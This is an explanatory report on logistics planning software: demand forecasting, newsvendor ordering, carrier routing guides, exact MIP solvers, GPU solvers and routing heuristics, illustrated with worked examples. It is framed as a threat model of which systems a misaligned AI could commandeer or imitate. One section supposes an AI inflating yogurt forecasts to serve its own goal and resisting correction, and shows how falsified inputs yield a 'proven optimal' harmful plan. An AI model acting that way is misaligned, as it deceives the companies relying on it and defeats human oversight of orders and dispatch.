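# Optimization solvers, learned models and AI agents in logistics: what each decides, and which a misaligned AI could take over or replace

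## How a logistics decision passes from forecast to truck

Logistics is the work of getting goods to where people want them. It involves deciding how much stock to hold and in which building, which trucking company to hire, what to load on each truck, and in what order the truck makes its stops. Large companies leave much of the arithmetic behind these decisions to several different kinds of software. If a general-purpose AI came to pursue goals that its developers and users never intended, which of these programs could it take control of, and which could it replace by doing the same work itself?

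The software comes from two traditions, as Betts recounts in a lecture for an MIT course on supply chains. Operations research, the practice of stating a decision as a mathematical problem and computing a good or best answer, took shape in 1947, when the US Air Force asked the mathematician George Dantzig to mechanize its planning. Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data, grew out of psychology and statistics in the 1950s. The two fields developed largely separately until about ten years ago, and many companies now use both to handle the same order.

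### Six kinds of planning software

A planning problem has an objective, the quantity to minimize or maximize (such as miles driven), and constraints, the conditions the plan must satisfy (such as no truck over its weight limit). The programs that handle all or part of such a problem fall into six kinds.

- An exact solver takes a stated problem and searches for the best plan, usually by a method called branch-and-bound. It also returns a bound, a proven limit on how much better any other plan could be. Its typical input is a mixed-integer program (MIP), in which some decisions must be whole numbers, since nobody can open half a warehouse.
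- A heuristic is a procedure that finds good plans quickly without proving that they are the best.
- A rule engine applies fixed if-then instructions, such as "reorder when stock falls to 40".
- A forecasting model predicts a quantity, such as next week's demand or the travel time to a store. It does not choose an action.
- A learned policy is a trained model whose output is the decision itself: order 48 units, or drive to this customer next. Developers often train one by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.
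- An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it reads information, calls tools and takes actions toward a goal. A language model on its own only produces text, a line that *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a joint statement by operations researchers and practitioners, also draws.

### One order of yogurt

The example in this section is a supermarket that is running low on yogurt. It is a composite, because companies differ at every step between the low stock and the truck.

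It starts with a forecasting model, which predicts how many tubs customers will buy in the coming days. Supply Chain Dive reports that Walmart predicts demand with its own neural network, using past demand, planned events and current trends. Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, tried deep learning but chose LightGBM, a lighter program that combines many small decision trees. *Building a dynamic inventory optimisation system* (Presbitero, Syren and colleagues, 2025) describes a weekly run that covers 5 million items in under two hours. For each item, it produces a range of possible demand levels over the next twelve weeks and the probability of each.

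A forecast is not yet an order. To get from one to the other, the retailer has to weigh the cost of running out against the cost of throwing yogurt away. The textbook version of this calculation is the newsvendor model. If a missed sale costs $c_u$ and an unsold tub costs $c_o$, the best stock level $Q$ is the one at which

$$P(\text{demand} \le Q) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

If the store loses 60 cents of profit on each missed sale and 40 cents on each wasted tub, it should stock enough to have a 60% chance of covering demand. If each wasted tub costs $1.40 instead, the figure drops to 30%, so the same forecast leads to a smaller order. Different forecasts can also lead to the same order. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* points out that it hardly matters whether predicted demand is 63.5 or 65.3 units if the product ships in cases of 24, because the store needs three cases either way.

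At one upmarket European supermarket chain, the replenishment system combines a forecast, a newsvendor calculation and the current stock level into a proposed order for each product, according to *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a field study of its stores. One designated employee per product group in each store then adjusts or confirms the proposal. Zalando's system simulates many possible futures and searches for the settings with the lowest total cost of storage, lost sales, overstock and handling. Awasthi, Dev and Nie (2026) describe the engine behind it as an extended (R, s, Q) policy. The basic version is a simple rule to check the stock every R days and order a quantity Q if it has fallen to s or below. So a rule engine can trigger the order, while forecasts and an optimizer supply the numbers in the rule. A learned policy could do the whole step at once. Walmart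 says it uses reinforcement learning, among other methods, to automate supply-chain decisions, according to SupplyChainBrain's *AI Allows Walmart to 'Even Anticipate' Changes in Supply Chain*.

The yogurt now needs a truck. A retailer with its own fleet may have one ready. Otherwise it hires a carrier, meaning a trucking company. In North America, retailers usually do this through a yearly auction in which carriers bid for each route between an origin and a destination (Caplice, 2021). An optimization model then picks a winner for each route, typically the cheapest carrier that meets the service requirements (Caplice, *In Truckload Procurement, Start Your (Relationship) Engine*, 2023). The winners and runners-up go into a ranked list called the routing guide. Whenever a load comes up, a rule engine in the transportation management system offers it to the carrier at the top of the list.

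Carriers may refuse a load, and many do when the market is tight. The system then offers it to the backup carriers in turn, which takes hours and costs money. *When Tendering Loads, Don't Go Chasing Waterfalls* (Caplice, 2025) cites MIT research in which the median price was 8% above the winning bid for the first backup carrier and 35% above it for the tenth. Caplice recommends getting live price quotes after the first refusal instead of continuing down the list. That may well be right, but Caplice is chief scientist at DAT, a freight exchange and data company with a commercial interest in live quotes.

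Building the load and planning the route come next, and Walmart does them together. Its system, Load Planner, covers all 47 of the company's US grocery distribution centers. The task is a version of the vehicle routing problem (VRP), that of serving a set of customers with a fleet at least cost, with more than 50 of Walmart's own rules on top. Mehrotra, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Walmart’s Supply Chain from Strategy to Execution*, explain how it works:

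1. A quick procedure builds a first set of routes.
2. A heuristic called tabu search improves them through many small changes, such as moving a stop to another route or swapping two stops. It keeps a list of recent moves that it may not reverse, so that the search does not go in circles.
3. For every candidate route, one module checks within milliseconds that the driver can complete it legally (US rules allow 11 hours of driving and require a 30-minute break). Another checks that the pallets fit, that each compartment of the trailer can hold the right temperature and that no axle carries too much weight.

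Load Planner has at most 15 minutes to plan the routes for a distribution center and one second to plan a truckload, so it relies mostly on heuristics. Walmart has much more time to decide where to build distribution centers, and it uses MIPs for that. But with over 30,000 zip codes to choose from, the full problem was too big for commercial solvers, so its engineers had to embed the model in a heuristic. The order in which workers pick cases off the warehouse shelves follows simple rules. Walmart calculated that Load Planner saved $91.5 million in fiscal year 2023 by eliminating 108,000 truck routes.

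Before anything moves, staff at a transportation command center review the planned routes and change them where necessary, for instance because a road is closed that day. Warehouse staff then review the loading plan, make any changes it needs, and load the truck. If a pallet turns out to be missing during loading, Load Planner computes a new arrangement around the pallets already on board.

The last step is dispatch, when a driver gets a route and the shipment leaves. An automated system at Walmart matches drivers to routes by their legal hours, location and availability. The company's *Retail, Rewired* (2025) presents it as a replacement for manual guesswork and back-and-forth.

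Agents have no fixed place in this chain. A planner might ask one to explain why the yogurt is on a late truck, or to rerun the routing with one store left out. A company could also let an agent send the offer to the carrier.

### Prediction, plan and execution authority

People call nearly all of this AI, which obscures the methods involved. *Retail, Rewired* describes Load Planner as a tool that "leverages AI", while the engineers' paper describes tabu search, simulated annealing (another heuristic) and MIP models, all of which are operations research methods. Walmart (2024) also sells its Route Optimization software to other businesses as "AI-powered". In another account, Walmart says "AI agents" choose which store or warehouse fills an online order, but an agent in that sense need not involve a language model.

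What a misaligned AI could take over depends less on the technique a program uses than on which of three jobs it does. It may predict a quantity, such as yogurt demand. It may compute a plan, such as an order for three cases or a route with four stops. Or it may have execution authority, which is permission to turn a plan into binding orders, bookings, payments or dispatches. Even careful writing fails to separate these jobs. For example, *AI could make a quarter of warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028* (Peachey, 2026) reports that more than half of organizations expect AI to "make or execute" over a quarter of their warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028, although executing a decision gives an AI much more power than making one.

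The three jobs in the yogurt order can easily be done separately, with one program forecasting demand, another turning the forecast into a proposed order, and a store employee confirming it. The work can also be split between companies. Zalando computes recommendations, and the merchants who sell through it can adjust them to their own stock settings. For the hired truck, part of the authority lies with the carrier, because no booking exists until the carrier accepts.

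A software setting can determine who has authority over a decision, so that authority isn't tied to any particular algorithm. IBM's transportation software lets a company offer loads to carriers one at a time in the order of its routing guide, or send an offer to a whole list of carriers at once and pick among those that respond. Even with the same carriers and freight, a person makes the final choice only under the second option.

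Gradual handovers of this kind also predate the current wave of AI. Betts describes a rule-based system that IBM ran at a semiconductor plant in Vermont in the 1980s. It first answered queries, then began to monitor the plant and make recommendations, and eventually made some decisions automatically, but only for a limited set of processes whose rules the staff understood well.

Store employees had the authority to change the replenishment system's proposals, but the counts in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* imply that they passed about 79% unchanged (8,925 out of 11,343). Whoever controlled the proposals would therefore have determined most of the orders without permission to place any. This evidence is only suggestive, because the data come from two groups of perishable products in three stores. The employees may also have accepted the proposals because they were good,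 and nobody tested whether they would have caught a bad one.

Employees who changed a proposed order did not always improve it. They were more likely to cut an order if the product had recently sold out, apparently because they mistook low sales for low demand, and those cuts made another stockout more likely. Blocking such cuts in a simulation reduced stockouts at little extra inventory cost. An earlier study, *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, found that store managers consistently modified the automated advice, and considered that they might have reasons of their own or see flaws in the system. There is therefore a case for letting people overrule the software, but the newer results give retailers a legitimate business reason to take some of that authority away from them.

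Managers also control decisions by choosing what the software should minimize and which constraints it must respect, and by making exceptions when conditions change. Someone who doubles the cost of waste in the newsvendor formula changes every yogurt order in the chain without changing the forecast or approving anything.

### What it would mean for an AI to take over

Betts classes all the AI in today's supply chains as narrow, meaning that a system built for one task needs retraining or a different algorithm to do another. LightGBM, for example, can't plan a route. A general-purpose AI is a single model that can do many kinds of work without being rebuilt for each, like the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model can be general-purpose without matching people at everything.

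A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A forecasting model that overestimates yogurt sales every August is making a mistake, but it isn't pursuing a goal. A misaligned general-purpose AI might produce the same inflated forecast because extra stock in a particular warehouse served some goal of its own, and it might then try to stop anyone from correcting it.

A misaligned AI could gain influence over logistics by commandeering a system or by imitating one. It commandeers a deployed system if it gains control over what the system decides or causes to happen. It imitates a system if it does the system's job independently, or produces output that others accept as the system's. For example, an AI that altered the demand forecast would commandeer the yogurt order, at least on days when the employee clicks "confirm", even though the optimizer in between would still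 work as designed. An AI that wrote its own loading plan would imitate Load Planner if the warehouse staff loaded the truck by that plan, even if Load Planner never ran.

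## Exact solvers and mixed-integer programming

An exact solver takes formulas as input, so someone first has to describe the trucks or warehouses as variables (the things to decide), an objective and constraints. Most mixed-integer programs (MIPs) in logistics are linear, which means that costs and loads add up, so two pallets take twice the space of one.

### Loading one truck

Suppose a truck can carry 10 tonnes and three shipments are waiting. Shipment A weighs 6 tonnes and is worth 60 to the company, B weighs 5 tonnes and is worth 45, and C weighs 5 tonnes and is worth 44. No shipment can travel in part. Let $x_A$ be 1 if A goes on the truck and 0 if it stays behind, and likewise for B and C. The MIP is

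$$\max\; 60x_A+45x_B+44x_C \quad\text{subject to}\quad 6x_A+5x_B+5x_C\le 10,\qquad x_A,x_B,x_C\in\{0,1\}$$

An obvious shortcut is to load the shipments in order of value per tonne. A goes first, at 10 per tonne, which leaves 4 tonnes of capacity, too little for either B or C. The load is therefore worth 60.

An exact solver starts by dropping the whole-number requirement. This gives the linear relaxation, a linear program (LP) in which any fraction of a shipment may travel. LPs are much easier to solve than MIPs. The best fractional load is all of A and four-fifths of B, worth 60 + 36 = 96. The relaxation also allows every load of whole shipments, so no such load can be worth more than 96.

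The solver must then find how much of that 96 is achievable. The standard method is branch-and-bound, which ZIB (2026), a mathematics institute in Berlin, credits to Ailsa Land and Alison Harcourt. The solver picks a shipment that came out fractional, splits the problem into one case where the shipment goes and one where it stays, and solves the relaxation of each. It drops a case that is impossible or whose bound is no better than a plan already found.

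| Case | Best load with fractions allowed | Bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decisions yet | A and 4/5 of B | 96 | Split on B |
| B goes | B and 5/6 of A | 95 | Split on A |
| B goes, A goes | None (11 tonnes) | – | Drop |
| B goes, A stays | B and C | 89 | Keep as best plan so far |
| B stays | A and 4/5 of C | 95.2 | Split on C |
| B stays, C goes | C and 5/6 of A | 94 | Split on A |
| B stays, C goes, A goes | None (11 tonnes) | – | Drop |
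| B stays, C goes, A stays | C | 44 | Drop, worse than 89 |
| B stays, C stays | A | 60 | Drop, worse than 89 |

No cases remain, so the best load is B and C together, worth 89. For three shipments, this method is more work than necessary, since a person could list the eight possible loads. With 100 shipments there are about $10^{30}$ possible loads, and the method is practical only because one good bound can rule out an enormous number of them at once.

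The optimality gap measures the search's progress as the difference between the value of the best plan so far and the best remaining bound, given as a percentage of the plan's value. With the shortcut's load of 60 and the first bound of 96, the gap is 60%. When the solver has found the load worth 89 but has not yet split the case where B stays, the bound is 95.2 and the gap is 7%. A company that stopped there would already have the best load but wouldn't know it, because the gap is only an upper limit on how much better another plan could be.

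Solvers also use cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional plans without excluding any feasible whole-number plan. A and B together weigh 11 tonnes, so at most one of them can travel, which gives $x_A+x_B\le 1$. A and C can't travel together either, so $x_A+x_C\le 1$. With these two cuts, the relaxation selects B and C, and the solver doesn't need to split the problem.

Writing the formulas and running a solver often isn't enough. Ma points out in the MIT lecture *Optimization in the Era of AI* that a weak formulation, one with loose bounds, can make the search practically endless. Solver developers also rely on many heuristics to decide which variable to split on, how to guess good plans early and which cuts to add. These heuristics affect how long the proof takes but not whether it is valid.

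### What an optimality proof covers

Suppose someone raises A's recorded value from 60 to 90 and changes nothing else. A is then worth more on paper than B and C together, 90 to 89, so the solver loads A alone and correctly reports an optimal plan with a gap of 0%. If A's true value is still 60, the company loses 29, about a third of the value the truck could have carried.

The proof establishes that no load satisfying the stated constraints scores higher on the stated objective, but not that the values, weights and constraints match the real world. Recording B as 100 kg heavier than it is would have the same effect as inflating A, because B and C would no longer fit together. If C has to stay frozen but nobody entered that as a constraint, the original optimal load, which scored 89, may spoil on the way.

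Many errors in the data don't change the solver's plan. For example, if A's recorded value is 88, the solver still picks B and C. This gives some protection against honest mistakes, but not much against someone who can run the model, because they can try different values until the plan changes.

A proof does protect against a faulty or tampered solver. In the original problem, the two cuts mean that $x_B$ and $x_C$ can each be at most $1-x_A$, so the value of any load is at most

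$$60x_A+45(1-x_A)+44(1-x_A)=89-29x_A\le 89$$

Anyone can check that line without trusting the program that found the plan. Proofs for real problems are far longer but work the same way. This check would catch a solver that recommended A alone in the original problem, but not the false value of 90, because the same algebra with 90 in place of 60 correctly shows that 90 is the maximum.

Ordinary solvers round their numbers and accept tiny violations of the constraints, so their solutions are optimal only within a tolerance. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a new mode in an open-source solver that solves mixed-integer programs without tolerances or rounding errors. The difference will rarely matter for loading a truck.

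### Routing as a mixed-integer program

The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP), in which each truck has a load limit, needs more variables but no new ideas. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) formulate it as follows in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*. The set $V$ contains the depot, which is location 0, and the customers, which are locations 1 to $n$. There are $K$ trucks, each with load limit $L$. Driving from $i$ to $j$ costs $c_{ij}$, and customer $i$ needs $d_i$ units of goods.

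There are two sets of yes-or-no variables. $x_{ij}^k$ is 1 if truck $k$ drives directly from $i$ to $j$, and $y_i^k$ is 1 if truck $k$ serves location $i$. The objective is to minimize the total cost of driving:

$$\min \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in V}\sum_{j\in V} c_{ij}\,x_{ij}^k$$

The first constraint is that exactly one truck visits each customer:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_i^k=1\quad\text{for every customer } i$$

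All $K$ trucks use the depot ($\sum_k y_0^k=K$), and a truck that serves a location must arrive there once and leave once:

$$\sum_{j\in V}x_{ji}^k=y_i^k\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{j\in V}x_{ij}^k=y_i^k\qquad\text{for every location } i \text{ and truck } k$$

No truck may carry more than its limit:

$$\sum_{i\in V} d_i\,y_i^k\le L\quad\text{for every truck } k$$

These rules still allow a nonsensical plan in which a truck goes from the depot to store 1 and back, and also drives in a circle between stores 2 and 3 without ever reaching them from the depot. The connectivity constraint rules this out. For any group $S$ of customers, a truck that serves some customer $h$ in the group must also drive out of it:

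$$y_h^k\le\sum_{i\in S,\;j\notin S}x_{ij}^k\qquad\text{for every group } S,\ \text{customer } h \text{ in } S \text{ and truck } k$$

With 20 stores and 4 trucks, the model has 1,680 variables for route legs. There are over a million possible groups $S$, so solvers usually leave out the connectivity constraints at first and add the ones that a candidate plan breaks. Companies can add their own rules, such as delivery windows, in the same way as the load limit. Every cost, demand and limit in the model comes from outside the solver, just as the value of shipment A did.

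### Where exact methods stop scaling

The CVRP is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method always finds the best plan without the running time exploding as customers are added. In practice, the difficulty depends a lot on how tight the bounds are. Uchoa (2024), in *Exact Algorithms for Vehicle Routing*, compares the CVRP with the travelling salesman problem, which has a single vehicle and no load limit. In that problem, cuts typically bring the gap down to 0.05% or less before any branching, and the search is short unless the problem is very large. The same approach to the CVRP left gaps of around 2%, and some problems with fewer than 100 customers needed a huge search.

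Researchers made progress by changing the formulation. The newer models have one variable for each complete route a truck could drive, instead of one for each leg. There are far too many routes to list, so the algorithm generates promising ones while running and combines them with cuts and branching. Uchoa reports that a test problem with 150 customers took five days to solve with an algorithm from 2012, three hours with one from 2014, and three minutes with another from 2014 by Uchoa and colleagues. Faster computers can explain only a small part of the speedup.

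Larger problems are still hard to solve exactly. Researchers test their methods on the X set, 100 routing problems with 100 to 1,000 customers that imitate the variety of real ones. By September 2024, exact methods had solved all 22 problems with fewer than 200 customers and 19 of the 21 with 200 to 299, but only 10 of the 25 with 300 to 499 and 4 of the 32 with 500 or more. Some runs took up to a month. Difficulty depends on more than size, since the largest solved problem had 855 customers and the smallest unsolved one had 279.

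Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) report in *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* that 61 of 100 benchmark problems have been solved to proven optimality. Most researchers believe the best known plans for the other 39 are optimal or within about 0.01% of it, because years of long runs with strong heuristics have failed to improve them, which is good evidence but not proof. For a new set of problems with 1,000 to 10,000 customers, the reference plans come from heuristics. Competitors improved on them 1,932 times in a 30-day contest, but the final plans improved on the organizers' starting plans by at most 0.42%.

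Companies accept a gap because closing it can take a long time and save very little. In one of Uchoa's examples, an exact algorithm spent seven days of computing time on a problem with 420 customers and found a plan that cost 1,817.59. The best heuristic plan had cost 1,817.86, or 0.015% more. A supermarket chain that plans its routes every day can't wait a week to save 0.015%, and its demand forecasts and travel times are probably wrong by much more than that.

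GAMS, which sells optimization software, argues in *Expanding the Focus Introducing the MIPfeas Benchmark* (2026) that many businesses need a good workable plan quickly more than they need proof that it is the best one. Its benchmark therefore penalizes a solver most heavily for finding no plan at all.

Real routing problems also seldom match the textbook versions. Walmart's, for example, includes dozens of company rules. Adapting a specialized exact algorithm to even one new variant takes a lot of expert work. Uchoa says companies have rarely used exact solvers for routing, although these solvers can now often solve problems with up to 100 customers in minutes, and more adaptable software exists. Uchoa expects companies to use exact methods much more in future, at least to measure how good their heuristics are.

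The record is better for problems other than routing. Mittelmann's talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019, updated March 2026) reports results on 240 varied MIPs with a limit of two hours each. The commercial solver COPT solved 219, while the open-source solvers HiGHS and SCIP solved 162 and 136. The results don't include Gurobi, CPLEX and Xpress, three of the best-known commercial solvers. In 2018 Gurobi's makers advertised a large lead over CPLEX and Xpress based on 99 of the 240 problems. They then apologized, and the owners of CPLEX and Xpress demanded that Mittelmann remove those solvers' results. Gurobi withdrew in August 2024, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*. Many commercial licences also forbid customers to publish comparisons, so a company choosing a solver often has to run its own tests.

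### Solvers on graphics chips

Until recently, almost all of this ran on ordinary processors (CPUs). Solver developers have now found a way to solve very large LPs on graphics chips (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once and run most modern AI.

The simplex method is the classic way to solve an LP. The plans that satisfy the constraints form a shape with flat sides, and some best plan always lies at a corner. Simplex moves from corner to corner, improving the plan until no neighbouring corner is better. Each step depends on the one before, so the work is hard to spread over many processors. Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the inside of the shape instead, but each step requires factorizing a large matrix, which takes a great deal of computation on the biggest problems.

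The newer GPU solvers mostly use a first-order method called primal-dual hybrid gradient (PDHG). It adjusts a plan and a set of prices in turn. In the truck example, there would be a price $p$ for each tonne of capacity. If shipment $i$ has value $v_i$ and weight $w_i$, one round of updates is

$$x_i\leftarrow \text{clip}\big(x_i+\tau(v_i-p\,w_i)\big),\qquad p\leftarrow \max\Big(0,\;p+\sigma\big(\textstyle\sum_i w_i\bar{x}_i-10\big)\Big)$$

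Here $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are small step sizes, "clip" keeps each $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and $\bar{x}_i$ is twice the new $x_i$ minus the old one, a correction that helps the process settle. A shipment worth more than the space it takes up moves onto the truck. If the truck is too full, the price of space rises. The process settles at a price of 9 per tonne, at which A is worth loading, C is not, and B breaks even. The result is the same fractional load as before, worth 96.

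*Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026) describes PDLP, a widely used refinement of the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG). Each step needs only multiplications and additions, with no matrix factorization. According to *D-PDLP* (2026), simplex and interior-point methods are highly effective on small and medium problems, but PDHG solvers were the first to handle truly large ones efficiently. GAMS (2026) lists COPT, Gurobi, HiGHS, Knitro and Xpress as solvers that added or updated a version of PDHG in about the past year, and says it is used for very large LPs when somewhat less precise answers may be acceptable.

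The most prominent claim about logistics comes from o9 Solutions, a planning-software vendor. In July 2026 it announced that NVIDIA's GPU solver cuOpt had solved a supply-chain linear program with about 30 million variables in 57.4 seconds. A CPU solver had taken 661.7 seconds, over 11 times as long, and the two objective values differed by 0.008%. The company says overnight jobs could now run on demand. If so, planners could react faster to a late ship or a closed warehouse, but they would have less time to review each plan.

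The tenfold speedup should be read with caution because the test covered a single dataset, o9 belongs to NVIDIA's startup program, and the announcement does not name the CPU solver. The speedup depends heavily on which solver was used. According to *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, which recalculates Mittelmann's results on 65 LPs as of January 2026, cuOpt was on average only 1.2 to 1.5 times faster than COPT on a CPU, depending on the averaging method, but at least 20 times faster than HiGHS on a CPU. A tenfold speedup is therefore plausible, but it could be due as much to a slow CPU solver as to a fast GPU. However, GPUs tend to help most on giant problems like o9's, so an average over 65 mostly smaller ones may understate their advantage.

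Results on giant LPs vary widely between solvers. The public test problem "supply-chain" has 201 million variables. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) reports solving it in 162 seconds on one GPU, compared with a published time of 2.5 hours for Gurobi on a CPU. In Mittelmann's test of other GPU solvers on the same problem, COPT's GPU version took 694 seconds, another solver took 4,611, and a February version of cuOpt failed. That version also failed on five of the other eleven giant problems in the test. o9 used a later version, which may be more reliable. These results support Mittelmann's advice to try several solvers on one's own problems.

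All of these results are for LPs, which allow fractions. Decisions such as which warehouse to open or which truck visits which store need whole numbers, and therefore a MIP solver, but o9's announcement says that cuOpt's is still under development. *Using GPUs to Solve LPs vs. MIPs*, a post by Touretzky, Luce and colleagues at Gurobi, explains why MIPs are harder to speed up. Branch-and-bound solves a long series of LPs that each differ only slightly from an earlier one, and simplex can start from the earlier answer and finish in a few steps. PDHG usually stops at an approximate answer that is not a corner, so the solver has to run another procedure, crossover, before it can branch. Gurobi has a commercial interest in this argument because its solver is mostly CPU-based, but it also offers PDHG and recommends it for some very large models.

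GPUs have been more useful for finding good MIP plans than for proving them optimal. In October 2026 GAMS gave several solvers ten minutes on each of 233 MIPs. cuOpt, which runs on GPUs, found a workable plan for 232 but proved only 86 optimal. HiGHS found plans for 217 and proved 128 optimal. To get around the licence restrictions, GAMS combined the results of three commercial solvers. Taking the best of the three on each problem gave 232 plans and 212 proofs, and taking the worst gave 221 plans and 144 proofs. On a measure of how quickly a solver gets close to the best plan, cuOpt scored better than the average of the three commercial solvers. Its score on the same type of GPU had improved tenfold since March.

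The comparison somewhat favoured cuOpt. GAMS (2026) noted in November that cuOpt ran with 20 processor threads and the other solvers with 10, and that NVIDIA provided hardware and advice. But the gap in proofs is too large for the extra threads to close, and a contest on 50 other MIPs suggests that cuOpt does not always lead in finding plans. ZIB reports that its winning entry, which combined heuristics on CPUs and GPUs, found workable plans for 47 problems, against 44 for Gurobi on default settings and 43 for cuOpt with only its heuristics switched on.

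## Heuristics and rule engines

Companies mostly rely on heuristics for daily route planning. Most routing heuristics, like Walmart's Load Planner, build a complete plan from scratch and then improve it step by step.

### Building a first plan

The simplest way to build a plan is the nearest-neighbour method. A truck goes from the depot to the closest customer, then to the closest remaining one, and so on until nothing more fits, and then the next truck starts. *Heuristics for Vehicle Routing Problem* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the last truck usually ends up poorly loaded. The method also works badly with delivery windows, because the closest customer may accept goods only in the evening, when it is too late to visit anyone else. Insertion methods do better here because they can place a customer wherever in a route the detour is shortest.

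The best-known construction heuristic is probably the savings rule, which Clarke and Wright published in 1964. It starts with a separate trip for every customer and then joins trips together. Suppose one store is 10 km from the depot, another is 12 km from it, and the two stores are 5 km apart. Separate trips take 20 + 24 = 44 km. A single trip to both takes 10 + 5 + 12 = 27 km, which saves 17 km. In general, joining customers $i$ and $j$ saves

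$$s_{ij}=c_{i0}+c_{0j}-c_{ij}$$

where $c$ is the distance between two places and 0 is the depot. The truck no longer drives back from $i$ and out again to $j$, but it does have to drive from one to the other. The heuristic calculates the saving for every pair of customers and works down the list from the largest. It joins two routes whenever the customers are at the ends of their routes and the combined load fits on one truck.

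Taking the largest saving first can be a mistake. Suppose there are four stores and each truck can serve two. Stores 1 and 3 are 10 km from the depot, and stores 2 and 4 are 12 km from it.

| Stores | Distance apart (km) | Saving (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 17 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 and 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 and 3 | 9 | 13 |
| 1 and 4 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 and 4 | 15 | 7 |

Four separate trips would take 88 km. The savings rule joins stores 1 and 2, which leaves 3 and 4 for the other truck. This saves 17 + 7 = 24 km, so the plan takes 64 km. Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 would save 32 km and take 56 km, so the rule's plan is 14% longer than the best one. It is still a useful place to start. *Learning to repeatedly solve routing problems* (2022) describes a modern algorithm for very large problems that begins with a version of the rule.

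### Local search

Local search takes a finished plan, tries small changes, and keeps any that improve the plan. In the example, swapping stores 2 and 3 between the trucks cuts the plan from 64 km to 56 km. Swapping stores 2 and 4 would lengthen it to 65 km, so the search rejects that change.

Besides swapping two stops, the usual moves are to shift a stop to another place and to reverse a stretch of a route. Reversing a stretch (called 2-opt) can remove a crossing, and on a flat map the shortest round trip never crosses itself. With 1,000 customers there are about half a million pairs, so programs usually try only pairs that are close together, which leaves about 20,000 if each customer has 20 candidate neighbours.

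The search stops at a local optimum, a plan that no single available move improves, though better plans may exist. Christiaens and Vanden Berghe (2016), in *A Fresh Ruin & Recreate Implementation for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem*, give an example with a round trip of length 26 through five points. Any reversal lengthens the trip to at least 26.06, but changing three legs at once shortens it.

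A stuck search can escape by accepting some changes that make the plan worse. Simulated annealing accepts a plan that is $\Delta$ km longer with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is a "temperature" that falls during the search. It accepts a 5 km increase 61% of the time at a temperature of 10, but less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 1. Threshold accepting uses no randomness and accepts any plan shorter than a gradually falling limit. *AILS-II* (2022), which presents a heuristic for large routing problems, tests seven such criteria, because a strict one leaves the search stuck and a loose one lets it spend time on poor plans. The lost time is the only harm from a loose criterion, since the program stores the best plan found so far separately.

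### Ruin-and-recreate

A swap changes only two customers. Ruin-and-recreate takes several customers out of the plan at once, leaves the rest where they are, and then puts the missing ones back. The version by Christiaens and Vanden Berghe repeats three steps:

1. It picks a customer at random and removes a stretch of consecutive stops from one or more routes nearby, about ten customers in all.
2. It puts them back one at a time, each in the cheapest place with enough room. It skips each possible place with a probability of 1%, so a customer occasionally ends up in the second-best one.
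3. It uses simulated annealing to decide whether to continue from the new plan or the old one.

The choice of customers to remove matters a great deal because it affects whether they can change trucks. Taking ten customers from all over the map frees a little room on many trucks, and most of the ten will go back where they came from. If whole stretches are taken from neighbouring routes instead, there is a lot of room on trucks that serve the same area, so customers can move between them. In the paper's experiments, the random skipping gave better final plans than always choosing the cheapest place.

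The method remains in use for very large problems. *ROAR* (2026) applies it to the travelling repairman problem, which is to find the route for a single vehicle that minimizes the customers' total waiting time. The algorithm stops when its time budget runs out, even if the plan is still improving, because a company needs a usable plan at a predictable time.

### Hybrid genetic search

Hybrid genetic search (HGS) works with a whole population of plans and combines them. Vidal (2020), in *Hybrid Genetic Search for the CVRP*, describes an open-source version:

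1. The program creates 100 random plans and improves each by local search.
2. It selects two parents. To select each one, it draws two plans at random and takes the fitter. Fitness depends on a plan's cost and on how much the plan differs from the ones most similar to it.
3. It writes each parent as one long sequence of customers, leaving out the returns to the depot. The child gets a random stretch from one parent and the remaining customers in the order of the other. If the parents are 1-2-3-4-5-6 and 6-5-4-3-2-1 and the stretch is 3-4, the child is 6-5-3-4-2-1.
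4. A procedure called Split cuts the child's sequence into truck routes in the cheapest way.
5. Local search improves the child, which then joins the population.

The program keeps two groups of plans, those that respect the load limits and those that break them. When a group reaches 65 plans, the program deletes 40, duplicates first and then the least fit. By default it stops after 20,000 rounds without improvement and returns the best plan in which no truck is overloaded.

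Keeping overloaded plans can lead to better legal ones. In the four-store example, a program that could only move one store at a time would have to put three stores on one truck before it reached the 56 km plan. HGS allows overloaded trucks but adds a penalty to the plan's cost for every unit of excess load. It raises or lowers the penalty as it runs to keep the share of local searches that end in a legal plan near 20%.

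Local search takes 80–90% of HGS's running time in the original version of PyVRP, a free routing package that Wouda, Lan and Kool (2024) built on Vidal's code. The package won two international competitions with HGS, but according to its documentation it now uses iterated local search, so a good routing heuristic doesn't need a population of plans. Iterated local search works on a single plan, changes it just enough to escape a local optimum, and runs local search again.

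*Enhancing CVRP Solver through LLM-driven Automatic Heuristic Design* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on problems with 100 to 1,000 customers. HGS came within about 0.11% of the best known plans on average, and a heuristic with a ruin step written by a language model came slightly closer.

### Reorder rules and carrier lists

A rule engine applies its rules without searching among alternatives. For example, a reorder rule for yogurt might have a trigger of 40 tubs and a target of 100. When stock is 38, the rule orders 100 − 38 = 62 tubs, and when stock is 41, it orders nothing. It never calculates what an empty shelf would cost or whether a larger order tomorrow would be cheaper.

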